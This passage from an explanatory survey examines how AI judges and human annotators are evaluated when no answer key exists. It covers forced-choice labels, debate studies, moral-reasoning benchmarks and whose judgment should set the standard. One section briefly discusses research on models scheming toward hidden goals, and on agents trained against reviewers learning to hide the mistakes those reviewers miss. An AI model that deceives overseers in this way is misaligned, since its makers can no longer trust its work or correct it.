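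| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would accept only "toxic" | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Would accept only "not toxic" | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Would accept either | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Picks "toxic" when either is acceptable | 20% | 80% | |
| **Forced answer is "toxic"** | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| **Accepts "toxic" as reasonable** | 70% | 70% | 30% |

Judge A agrees completely with the people about which answers are reasonable. They differ only when forced to choose one. People who could accept either answer usually give the friend the benefit of the doubt, while Judge A usually chooses the more cautious answer. The majority of the people's forced choices is therefore "not toxic" and the majority of Judge A's is "toxic", so the standard comparison counts Judge A as wrong. Judge B matches the people's forced answers perfectly but never indicates that both answers are reasonable.

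Suppose the platform wants to hide any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. Judge A would correctly hide this one, and Judge B would leave it up. The developer would have picked the wrong judge because of how people resolve a tie.

Slips add a smaller distortion. If one in ten of the people who would accept either answer overlooks "toxic", the share of forced "toxic" answers drops from 30% to 29%. You can't tell from the 29% alone whether it reflects people's opinions, their slips or their way of breaking ties. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even without slips, many different sets of opinions can produce the same forced answers, unless the options cover everything a rater might want to express.

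#### How much the wrong format costs

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including whether text was toxic, fluent or factually consistent. They picked the best judge by each of several measures of agreement with people, then checked how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated what share of outputs had a given property. Judges picked by standard forced-choice measures performed as much as 31% worse than those picked using response sets.

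When the task was rating the fluency of summaries, using a standard measure to choose a judge led to one whose estimate of the share of fluent summaries was 28 percentage points further off than the best judge's. On other tasks, using the standard measures led to the best judge.

The researchers had response sets from the models but not from people, so they had to assume how often people who picked one answer would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of values taken from the models. The best standard measure, which compares the full spread of answers instead of only the majority answer, did nearly as well as response sets until the assumed rate reached about 20 to 30%. The 31% is also the largest loss they found, not a typical one. Whether developers often pick bad judges this way depends on how people really answer, which a modest survey could measure.

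Such a survey would also do much to fix the problem. In the experiments, collecting both kinds of answer on about 100 items was enough to estimate how raters break ties, and this worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. The method assumes that all raters break ties the same way, which may not be true if some lean toward caution and others toward leniency. A simpler solution is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it.

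Response sets don't solve the problem of annotators who have no opinion. One annotator may mark both answers after careful thought, while another may mark both because the question means nothing to them. The developer would need to offer a separate "no opinion" option to tell the two apart.

### Testing a model as one more annotator

A developer may want only to know whether a model could take the place of a human annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide this without an answer key. It requires at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items, and works like this:

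1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, measure how well the model's answer matches those of the remaining annotators, and how well the omitted annotator's answer matches them.
3. Count the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the omitted annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Run a statistical test of whether the model's share is higher than the annotator's minus a small allowance. The allowance reflects the fact that models are cheaper.
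5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

In the original experiments, nine of ten datasets had at least one of six models pass with some version of the instructions. This count is generous because, with many combinations tried, some could pass by luck. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to projects where different people label different items, using repeated random draws of their labels instead of following each annotator. In its experiments with real data, models passed in about half of the setups, and the results depended mainly on the task.

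Passing shows that the model agrees with the group about as well as the group's own members do. If the group judges medical answers by their confident tone, a model that does the same will pass.

The test also favors a model that agrees with the majority. Suppose five annotators rate replies to personal dilemmas, and four always prefer frank advice while the fifth always prefers caution. A model that always prefers frank advice passes because it ties with each of the four and beats the fifth every time. A model that always prefers caution ties with the fifth but loses to the other four, so it fails. If the developer replaced all five people with the model that passed, the fifth annotator's view would disappear from the data. For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified test that accounts for minority opinions.

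With only three annotators, the minimum, the test can pass models with opposite preferences. Suppose two annotators always prefer frank advice and one always prefers caution. A model that always prefers caution ties with all three, and the allowance turns these ties into wins, so the model passes. A model that always prefers frank advice also passes. A developer who expects persistent disagreement therefore needs more than three annotators.

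### What a developer can still check

Without an answer key, a developer can't show that a judgment about the care home is correct. The developer can still check whether annotators paid attention, would give the same answer again, and understood the question the same way, and whether a model reproduces the spread of their opinions.

Annotators' attention is the easiest thing to test because it takes only a few items with obvious faults. For example, a reply that merely repeats the user's words is bad under any sensible view of helpfulness, but one PRISM annotator gave such a reply 91 points on one occasion and 50 on another.

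To check stability, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't simply remember their first answer. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to find someone who answers at random but too few for finer comparisons, since an annotator who repeats an answer 80% of the time could easily score from 60 to 95% on 20 repeats. AI judges need the same check. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured how inconsistent models are with their own ratings across several text-generation tasks.

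Repeats also help separate noise from real differences of opinion. Suppose annotators choose between two answers and give the same one again 80% of the time, while two different annotators agree only 60% of the time. If everyone has a settled view and is equally prone to random lapses, two people with the same view should agree 80% of the time and two people with opposite views 20%. Agreement of 60% then means that about two thirds of pairs share a view, which corresponds to a split of roughly 79 to 21 in the group. If different annotators also agreed 80% of the time, there would be no sign of a split. This calculation requires repeats and relies on strong assumptions.

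Annotators may give stable answers but interpret the question differently. One who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look perfectly reliable. Developers can ask annotators to explain the criterion in their own words, or have them rate information, comfort and practical use separately. If the disagreement disappears once annotators rate the same quality, it was about what "helpful" means.

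Misunderstandings about the question can also affect ratings by AI judges. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines three papers that used SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, to test models as judges of fluency. The human raters had scored individual sentences from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. One paper gave its model a different definition and a scale from 1 to 3. Another used the original definition but confused lack of fluency with disfluency, a speech disorder, and the third didn't define fluency. Under these conditions, a model may disagree with the human raters because of the instructions, and even when they agree, it isn't clear what they agree about.

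Once a developer has decided whose views a model should reflect, it can compare the model's answers with the full spread of opinion in that group. If 60% of the group consider the care-home reply helpful, a good judge should predict about 60% rather than just label the reply "helpful". Estimating that share takes many more annotators than a majority vote does. When three out of five people approve of a reply, the true share in the population could be from about 15 to 95%. With 100 people, the margin of error shrinks to about 10 percentage points.

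Annotators who have no opinion also distort this measurement. Suppose people with an opinion approve of the reply by 80 to 20, but 30% of annotators have no opinion and choose at random. The recorded split will be 71 to 29, and a model that matches it will overstate how divided people are. A "no opinion" option would reduce the distortion, although some people would use it to avoid a hard question.

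## Do results on checkable questions carry over to contested and moral ones?

Nobody has a verified answer to whether the man should move his mother into a care home. A developer who wants good ratings of the chatbot's advice may therefore assume that annotators, judges and oversight methods that do well on questions with known answers will also do well on questions without them. For example, a company might choose annotators by their scores on medical facts and then ask them to rate advice about families.

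Four things have to be true for this to work:

- Both kinds of question draw on the same skills. Someone who is good at spotting false quotations may be no better than others at deciding how much the mother's wish to stay at home should count.
- People and models make the same kinds of mistake on both. An annotator who trusts a confident tone will probably do so everywhere, but one who is still angry about a grandparent's care home may go wrong only on this topic.
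- The incentives are the same. Annotators who suspect a hidden gold question have a reason to be careful, and may relax when a question obviously has no key.
- The unchecked questions have better and worse answers. Otherwise there is nothing to get right.

People often generalize from what they have tested to what they haven't. A driving examiner watches someone for half an hour on local roads, and the license is then valid on every road in the country. Generalizing from checkable questions is also fairly safe for the factual part of a moral question. If the chatbot tells the man that his mother qualifies for a home nurse and she doesn't, the advice is bad whatever he values, and a method that exposes false claims will help.

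Accident records can show whether people who pass the driving test drive more safely, but moral advice has no equivalent. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, make the general point that researchers can't directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task if they can't evaluate performance on that task. Researchers can test whether a method that works on stories also works on medicine, and then on law, but they can't test whether it works on questions that have no answer key.

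### Facts that divide the public

Controversial factual questions seem like a good midpoint between checkable and moral questions, because people have strong opinions about them but evidence can still settle them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States. Half held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19, and half were skeptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

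The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. They marked each claim true or false, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again. The models could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges could not read the sources themselves.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
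| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. It beat consultancy by 15 points among mainstream judges, but half of that gap came from consultancy making them less accurate. Among skeptics the gap was under five points and could be due to chance. As in the earlier debate experiments, the result depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Judges were right about 84% of the time with a truthful consultant and 37% with an untruthful one, so a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time would have matched debate.

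The comparison is also slightly biased toward debate. Everyone did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then invited back for the debates the 51 judges who had engaged most thoughtfully. These judges knew hardly more about the claims beforehand, but practice and selection may have made them better at following an argument.

A bigger limitation is that skeptics' beliefs about the pandemic hardly affected their answers, since before any help they were only two to four points less accurate than mainstream judges. Many of the claims were about things people don't argue over, such as whether men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus. The researchers had also kept only claims with checkable facts. The study is good evidence that debate helps people on both sides of a divisive subject get facts right, but it doesn't test questions such as whether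 schools should have closed. Two people could accept the correct verdict on all 121 claims and still disagree about school closures.

Carro and colleagues chose topics that were unfamiliar rather than divisive, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and supersonic passenger flight. They had 507 human participants in five conditions. In the main debate condition, people picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy in the consultancy condition fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

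The size of that gain is partly luck. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so guessing again at random would also have improved its score. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and with so few people, the true rate behind the final score of 57.6% could be from about 47 to 67%. But two other groups also answered before and after reading a debate, and then discussed it with other people or with AI models. Across all three groups, accuracy before any discussion rose from about 48% to 59%, which is hard to attribute to chance.

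The researchers also tested whether the benefit of reading a debate about one aspect of a topic carries over to a question about another aspect of the same topic. Participants were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the difference was well within the range of chance. The benefit was hard to confirm even between two questions about supersonic aircraft, so it would be rash to assume that it carries over from supersonic aircraft to care homes.

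Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. In another test, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from either a true or a false general belief about each topic. After the debates, it was slightly more accurate when it had started from the true belief and slightly less accurate when it had started from the false one. If debate sometimes strengthens whatever the judge already believes, that would matter more on a moral question, because nobody could tell which starting belief was false.

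Carro and colleagues avoided politically polarized topics because these often have no agreed right answer, so a debate that changed people's minds wouldn't show that their judgment had improved. The same reasoning applies to nearly every experiment on debate. Researchers need an answer key to detect improvement, so they leave out the questions where it would be most useful to know whether debate works.

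### Questions that divide experts

Experts sometimes disagree even when they have the same information and years of practice. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry who had rated patent-based business proposals on technical validity, specificity, market size, need, competitive advantage and innovativeness. The researchers then tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's scores.

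The study by Lin and colleagues comes close to testing directly whether results carry over, because the same experts judged the same proposals on different types of question. In one set of experiments, the model matched the experts' exact score 36% of the time on technical validity and 4% on innovativeness. The researchers conclude that judgments grounded in the text are easier to learn than those that depend on outside knowledge or values.

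That explanation doesn't quite fit. The model matched 34% of the scores for market size, which a proposal's text can hardly settle. Random guessing would match more than 4% of the time on any scale of ten points or fewer, so the model must have kept giving scores for innovativeness that the experts seldom gave, perhaps because it was more generous. Correcting for that might remove much of the gap. The study doesn't report how often the experts agreed with one another, so it is hard to say how much of the problem comes from the subject and how much from the model.

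When the experts rated some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, though none moved by more than one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight ratings, so the true rate could be very different. After scoring, the experts also wrote down the criteria they had used. Given these criteria along with the expert's background, the model matched seven of the nine experts less well than it did with the background alone. The experts may have described a tidier method than the one they had used, so a judge that applies written rules perfectly could still be bad at predicting their decisions.

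OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians on replies to people who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on the chatbot. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable replies from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. But they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

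How good that is depends on how many replies were desirable. If half were, the agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54. If 80% were, kappa falls to between 0.09 and 0.28. The agreement rate also limits what a gold label can do. When two randomly chosen clinicians agree on a share *a* of the replies, the most that any single set of labels can match the average clinician is

(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

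or about 82% when *a* is 0.71 and 87% when it is 0.77. A judge that matches the gold labels more often than this has learned the views of whoever settled the disagreements.

The reduction in undesirable replies can still be real, since scattered disagreement rarely reverses a comparison between two models. The automated scores in the same announcement, however, measure compliance with OpenAI's written guidelines, not clinical approval. The new model complied 92% of the time on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. Clinicians had reviewed the guidelines, but a quarter of clinicians could still reject a reply that follows them.

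### Criteria written by moral philosophers

*MoReBench* (2025) scores models on their reasoning about moral dilemmas, without specifying which verdicts are correct. Its 1,000 dilemmas include whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked, and whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. For each dilemma, an expert in moral philosophy listed at least 20 things that good reasoning should include or avoid, and weighted them by importance. A second expert reviewed the list. In total, 53 experts wrote 23,018 criteria. An AI judge then checks which criteria a model's reasoning meets.

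Two experts checked a sample of the models' responses and agreed well on whether they met the criteria, with a kappa of 0.75. That figure doesn't measure agreement on whether the criteria belonged there. Two philosophers can agree that a reply mentions the friend's feelings while disagreeing about whether it needed to.

*MoReBench* tested whether its criteria were fair to both sides of a dilemma, using 30 cases. One group of experts wrote a good analysis of each case for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group wrote one for the opposite conclusion. The two sets of analyses scored almost the same on average (0.53 and 0.55), which the paper presents as evidence that the criteria don't favor either conclusion.

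The test could not have found such a bias. Even if the criteria for every case had strongly favored one conclusion, random assignment would have had each group argue for it about half the time, so the groups' average scores would still have been about equal. To find the bias, the researchers would have needed to look at the gap between the two analyses' scores in each case. Analyses that the experts had written to be good earned only a little over half of the maximum score, so one philosopher's good answer left out much of what another had listed. The analyses were only about 500 words long, which must explain part of this.

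*MoReBench* also allows a rough test of whether checkable skills carry over. If they do, the models that are best at mathematics and programming should also reason best about the dilemmas. The researchers found almost no relationship, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.22 for four well-known benchmarks. But they compared only about 14 models, so a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.67. The scores may also have measured something other than the quality of reasoning. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same family, and the researchers suspect this is because small models spell out more of their reasoning and so meet more criteria.

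#### The same data, read the other way

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the low scores come mostly from the criteria. They first gave models the philosophers' task of writing criteria for each dilemma. The lists from three leading models covered 84 to 89% of what the philosophers had listed, although the same models' ordinary answers had scored only 68 to 72%. Apparently the models could produce most of these points when asked for criteria, but left some out of answers meant for a reader.

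The researchers next checked the wording of the criteria. The instructions for *MoReBench* required each criterion to describe something that most good responses would include. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria and proposed a rewrite for any it found too specific. After a review by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers changed 44% of the criteria. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

A rise of 18 points from rewording shows how much a moral gold label can depend on its author's phrasing. It doesn't show that the new wording is better, since easier criteria raise scores whether or not the old ones were too strict. AI models also decided which criteria were too specific, and one of them, GPT-5.4, saw its own score rise by 19.6 points. The new criteria distinguish less well between models. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored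 90.2. Either small models are nearly as good at this as large ones, or the test has become too easy to show the difference.

Deciding which criteria are too specific can be a moral judgment. In the care-home case, one philosopher might require a reply to ask what the mother wants. A more general version would require only that the reply consider everyone affected. More replies would pass, including some that discuss the mother's safety but never mention her wishes. Someone who thinks her wishes should come first would say that the general version removed the point of the criterion.

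Zhu and Lazar also found that criteria listed only by the models outnumbered those listed only by the philosophers by more than two to one. Many of the models' additional criteria concerned how to frame an answer, such as separating facts from assumptions. The two sides contributed about equally on consequences, harm and benefit. A longer list isn't necessarily better, and no experiment compared it with the natural baseline, which is what several philosophers would produce independently for the same dilemma. If two philosophers covered only 70% of each other's points, a model that covered 89% would be doing very well.

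### Are there moral experts?

Using philosophers' criteria as a gold standard assumes that philosophers are better than other people at answering moral questions. Leading philosophers in the mid-twentieth century denied this. C. D. Broad wrote that philosophers had no special information about right and wrong. Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing right from wrong is largely a matter of caring about the difference, so an honest person is not an expert in anything.

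Singer (1972), in *Moral Experts*, replied that caring is not enough when values conflict, as when a wealthy man overpays you and you could either tell him or give the money to famine relief. To answer such questions well, people have to gather information, select what is relevant, combine it with a basic moral position, and guard against their own bias. Someone deciding whether to eat meat, for example, needs to know how farms treat animals and how a vegetarian diet affects health, and to remember that liking meat may bias them. Singer argued that people who know moral concepts and arguments, and have time to think, should reach a soundly based conclusion more often than people who don't.

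Checkable questions can test part of this. A developer can find out whether someone gathers accurate information, and can check for bias by seeing whether their verdict changes when the same case affects their own interests. But no answer key covers the basic moral position. A "soundly based" judgment is also not necessarily "right". Two philosophers could follow every step and still disagree about eating meat because one gives animal suffering more weight. On Singer's view, then, a moral gold label can show that somebody reasoned carefully, but someone else might reason just as carefully and choose a different label.

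Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects several common arguments against moral expertise, including that philosophers disagree too much and that nobody can identify the experts. He doubts that philosophers are moral experts because moral theories rest on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know and use. If he is right, philosophers could help to write clear criteria and find contradictions among them, but a developer would have no reason to prefer their verdicts to those of thoughtful people from other backgrounds.

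Even if moral experts exist, a developer has to find them. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can decide which of two experts to trust. He listed five kinds of evidence: how well each expert argues against the other, whether further experts agree, what qualifications they have, whether interests or biases might sway them, and how often they have been right before. Their track record is often the most useful. For example, someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day.

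Moral experts can't demonstrate their expertise through checkable predictions, as astronomers can by predicting eclipses. A developer can look up whether a philosopher was right about how many people a policy would affect, but not whether they were right about its fairness. Without a track record, the other kinds of evidence are weaker. A skilled debater may win with a bad position, and a degree in moral philosophy shows that other philosophers approved of someone's work. Agreement counts for more when people reach it independently, as Goldman stressed. In *MoReBench*, 83% of the experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, so many of them probably read the same books and had similar teachers.

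A developer that accepts Singer's argument can hire people trained in ethics and check their facts and consistency, but it still can't check whether they have good moral judgment. However carefully these experts work, the developer can't be sure the gold labels are right.

### Research judgments that stay disputed

Experts can also keep disagreeing about questions that do have a right answer. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examine a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make their successors safe. That research produces an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. Whether the model is scheming has a right answer, but nobody can safely find it by releasing the model and waiting.

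Methods such as debate are supposed to help by breaking a hard question into parts that a person can check. Some parts of a safety assessment can be checked, such as whether an experiment's code works, but others remain matters of judgment. For example, researchers might train a small model to deceive and then show that a monitoring tool catches it. Two experts can agree on every number in that experiment and still disagree about how relevant it is to a much more capable model that nobody trained to deceive.

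Bowkis and colleagues say that current oversight methods assume one person can judge each part of a question clearly and correctly. They accept that breaking up a question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but leave open how often that is true in safety research. A test on mathematics problems can't show how often, because a checkable problem breaks down into checkable steps.

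Putting the parts back together requires judgment too. Suppose researchers start with a 20% probability that a model is scheming, and ten studies each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the probability drops to about 1 in 4,000. If all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, they may provide no more evidence than one study, which would leave the probability at about 1 in 9. Even if every study is correct, experts could still disagree about which figure is closer to the truth.

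Training can make results on checkable questions an even less reliable guide to performance on contested and moral ones. When developers reward AI agents for research that reviewers approve, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that reviewers miss. An agent could therefore have an excellent record on questions with known answers and still make convincing errors on other questions.

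Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would avoid part of this problem. It would use research questions that scientists answered only after a model's training data ended. Non-experts and the model would work with the evidence available beforehand, and the researchers would score their answers against the later result. This would test judgment on questions that were open at the time, which is much closer to the real task than an exam is. It would still include only questions that evidence eventually settled, and those may be the easier ones.

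A moral version of the experiment would be much harder to build. Researchers could take an old dispute on which opinion has since converged, such as whether slavery was acceptable, and test whether a method leads people from the arguments of the time to the modern view. But today's participants and models already know how that dispute ended. A new dispute would avoid this problem, but researchers might have to wait generations for opinion to converge, and even then they would have to assume it had converged on the right answer.

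## Whose judgment should count as the standard?

When annotators disagree about whether a chatbot should have told a man what to do about his mother, someone still has to decide which label the developer records. Coyne argues that who should decide depends on what the annotators are there to do, and that developers rarely specify this.

### Three roles for annotators

Annotators may be standing in for the people who design the system. The designers know how they want the model to behave but have no time to rate tens of thousands of outputs, so annotators rate them as the designers would. Coyne calls this role "extension". Designers are free to overrule any label they disagree with, because the labels are meant to reflect their own judgment.

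When annotators serve as evidence, they know something the designers don't. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or what a community thinks. Designers who disagree with them then have a reason to change their minds.

Annotators can also have authority, meaning their decision counts because of who they are, even if the designers think it is mistaken. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. A lone crowdworker lacks this authority. To have it, a group must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the company probably has to agree to follow its decisions.

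Each role calls for a different way of organizing the work:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which reply best fits company policy? | The designers' gold labels, or agreement | One verdict per item |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among annotators | Usually one verdict per item |
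| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | The share giving each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to say this? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Gold labels suit extension because the annotators are trying to match the designers' opinion, so any departure from it is a mistake by definition. They undermine authority because screening with them removes people whose own judgment is supposed to count. Suppose a company invites 1,000 randomly chosen people to decide whether its chatbot may criticize politicians, and 600 of them are against it. The designers, who are also against it, test everyone on similar questions before the vote and drop those who often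 disagree with them. The remaining panel votes almost unanimously against allowing criticism, and the company can announce overwhelming public support for the rule, although only 60% of the people it invited were in favor of it.

Agreement scores don't suit a representative panel either, since a panel that represents a divided public should disagree. Coyne considers agreement a suitable check for facts, but a gold label from a medical reference book would better test whether annotators know the safe dose, and it wouldn't turn them into stand-ins for the designers.

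### Four cases

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing a role for each, instead of asking one group which reply is better overall.

When annotators judge whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, their role is mostly to extend the company's own judgment. No tone is objectively correct, and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. It may still want evidence about what customers like.

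Whether a chatbot gave the correct dose of a medication is a question of fact, and the designers have no special knowledge of dosing. They should recruit people who have that knowledge and let those people correct them.

Coyne's example for offensiveness is a chatbot that reproduces offensive words from popular music. A developer can find out whether this offends people by asking a representative sample. But even if 70% say yes, the developer still has to decide whether the chatbot should quote the lyrics to a fan who asks for them.

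For political controversy, Coyne recommends authority. The example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks the choice of whether to state it needs democratic input. This is the least convincing of the four cases, because a representative panel could vote for silence, and the chatbot would then withhold a plain fact from people who had asked for it. A developer could limit this danger by using evidence to settle who won and asking the panel only for a general rule on when a chatbot may decline to state established facts.

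Splitting up the questions means that the answers must later be combined. A reply can be accurate but offensive, and the training process needs a single score for it. Coyne acknowledges that somebody has to decide how much each quality counts, and that this decision could itself be a matter for extension, evidence or authority.

### Processes that contradict themselves

Coyne describes three ways a process can be inconsistent about its annotators' role. One is self-defeat, where parts of the process work against each other. For example, a developer that wants to learn a community's standards defeats its own purpose by removing annotators who disagree with the designers.

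Coyne finds mild cases of mixed standards in the early papers. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's labelers for agreement with its researchers, but it also asked them which groups' sensitive speech they could recognize, which suggests that it wanted knowledge the researchers lacked. Anthropic left the meaning of "harmful" to its crowdworkers but discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, which mixed the researchers' judgment into the workers'. Neither seems a serious fault, and such a project would be hard to run without answering workers' questions.

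Fragmentation happens when the instructions don't say whose standard to apply. For example, OpenAI told its labelers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One labeler might apply company policy, another their own conscience, and another their guess at what most people would say. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why annotators so often disagree. A developer could test this cheaply by having three groups of labelers rate the same replies, each with a different instruction about whose view to take.

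The most troubling inconsistency is misattribution, where a company describes its process one way and runs it another. The company that filtered its panel of 1,000 did this. If its chatbot later causes harm, the company can say that the public chose the rule, even though the designers had removed most of the people who would have chosen differently. Coyne compares this to what Alan Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering, in which someone keeps control while seeming to pass responsibility to someone else.

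One objection to the whole account is that designers always stay in control. They choose the annotators' role, write the questions and pay the wages, so the annotators' authority may look nominal. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then let them make their own decisions. These agencies show that delegation is possible, but they usually have a founding law, secure budgets and courts to defend their independence, and annotators have none of these. A company's promise to follow a panel means little if the company can withdraw it after seeing the result. It would mean more if the company published in advance which decisions it would accept and on what grounds it could refuse.

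### The case for each candidate

The best reason to let the developer set the standard is that somebody has to answer for what a chatbot does, and a company that wrote its own rules can't blame a panel for them. Coyne adds that companies have their reputation at stake, and perhaps an interest in free expression, when their products talk to people. The drawback is that a few employees, whom users didn't choose, would decide how a widely used system handles questions on which its users deeply disagree.

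Expert knowledge matters most where mistakes eventually come to light. A panel of pharmacists doesn't need to match the population's demographics. But knowing a drug's risks doesn't give a pharmacist any special right to decide how much risk a patient should accept, and moral philosophers probably don't have that right either.

People who would suffer a harm often recognize it when others miss it. Someone who has received racist abuse may know that an innocent-looking phrase is a coded insult. Coyne points out that diversity matters more than proportional representation in a group meant to find such harms. A community that makes up 2% of the population would supply about two people in a random sample of 100, too few to show how its members differ.

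Using the judgment of a representative public as the standard can give it legitimacy. People have more reason to accept a rule they dislike if everyone had a fair say in it, particularly if they win some of the other votes. A minority that loses every time has much less reason to do so. Members of the public may also lack the time or background to understand what a rule would do.

Finally, the standard could be each user's own judgment. The man with the aging mother might want a firm recommendation, while another son in the same position might want only a list of considerations. A chatbot trained on the average of their preferences may satisfy neither. Letting each user decide means that users don't have to agree, but it works badly when the answer affects someone else. If the man wanted help pressuring his mother to sign over her house, his satisfaction with the reply would be a poor measure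 of its quality.

### One remark and several majorities

Even after a developer has decided to ask the public, it has to decide how much each person's answer counts. Suppose raters judge whether a remark about an ethnic minority is acceptable. Members of that minority make up a fifth of the raters, and 10% of them accept the remark. Among the other raters, 60% accept it. The overall share is

0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.50

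so exactly half of the raters accept the remark. If the minority's answers have a total weight of w, the share becomes 0.6 − 0.5w, and the label changes with w.

| Whose views the label should reflect | Weight of the minority | Share accepting the remark | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A platform where one user in ten belongs to the minority | 10% | 55% | Acceptable |
| The raters as recruited | 20% | 50% | Tie |
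| Both groups equally | 50% | 35% | Unacceptable |
| Only the people the remark is about | 100% | 10% | Unacceptable |

The developer cannot use accuracy to choose the right row. Accuracy compares predictions with a label, and the label depends on the weights, so the weights have to be chosen before accuracy can be calculated. Even if a model predicted both groups perfectly, it would output 60% and 10%, and the developer would still not know which label to record.

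The choice of gold label also affects who passes a screening test. If the label is "acceptable", 90% of raters from the minority get this question wrong, compared with 40% of the others. If it is "unacceptable", 10% of raters from the minority get it wrong, compared with 60% of the others.

Coyne's roles at least clarify what the weights are for. A developer that wants to know how a platform's users will react should weight people by their share of those users. A developer that wants to know whether the remark hurts people should listen mainly to the minority. If the raters are deciding what the rule should be, the weights are a question of fairness, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a small group deserves extra protection.

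### Letting someone choose the jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a tool that forces somebody to choose the weights openly. It uses 107,620 social media comments that people had rated for toxicity, with five ratings for each comment and 17,280 raters in all. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", two raters of the same comment disagreed 36% of the time. The tool works like this:

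1. The person running the system describes a jury, usually of 12, by characteristics such as gender, race and politics.
2. The software picks raters from the dataset who fit the description, and predicts how each would rate a new comment.
3. It averages the 12 predictions.
4. It repeats this with 100 different sets of jurors and takes the median result.

The researchers asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analyzed 16 of them. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of raters, which was 74% White. The juries changed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided the raters. Some of these changes may come from the model rather than the jurors, since the ordinary classifier was a different and less accurate model. A comparison with a jury that had the same make-up as the original pool would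 have separated the two effects.

The experiment also shows that little can be inferred about a person's judgment from their group. On a scale from 0 to 4, the ordinary classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 on average. Adding information about raters' groups reduced this error only to 0.81, while adding information about the individuals as well reduced it to 0.61. A developer that consults a few members of a minority and assumes they speak for the rest could therefore badly misjudge what the group thinks.

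Coyne classifies jury learning under authority because it asks who should decide, but the method doesn't fit Coyne's conditions well. The jurors are neither a random nor a representative sample, and they never see the comment being judged. The person running the system keeps the final decision and can try another jury if the verdict is unwelcome. Gordon and colleagues recognize that someone could leave out a relevant group or use the jury to escape blame. They say that organizations remain responsible for their classifiers' decisions and recommend that they publish the make-up of their juries.

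### Collecting more views

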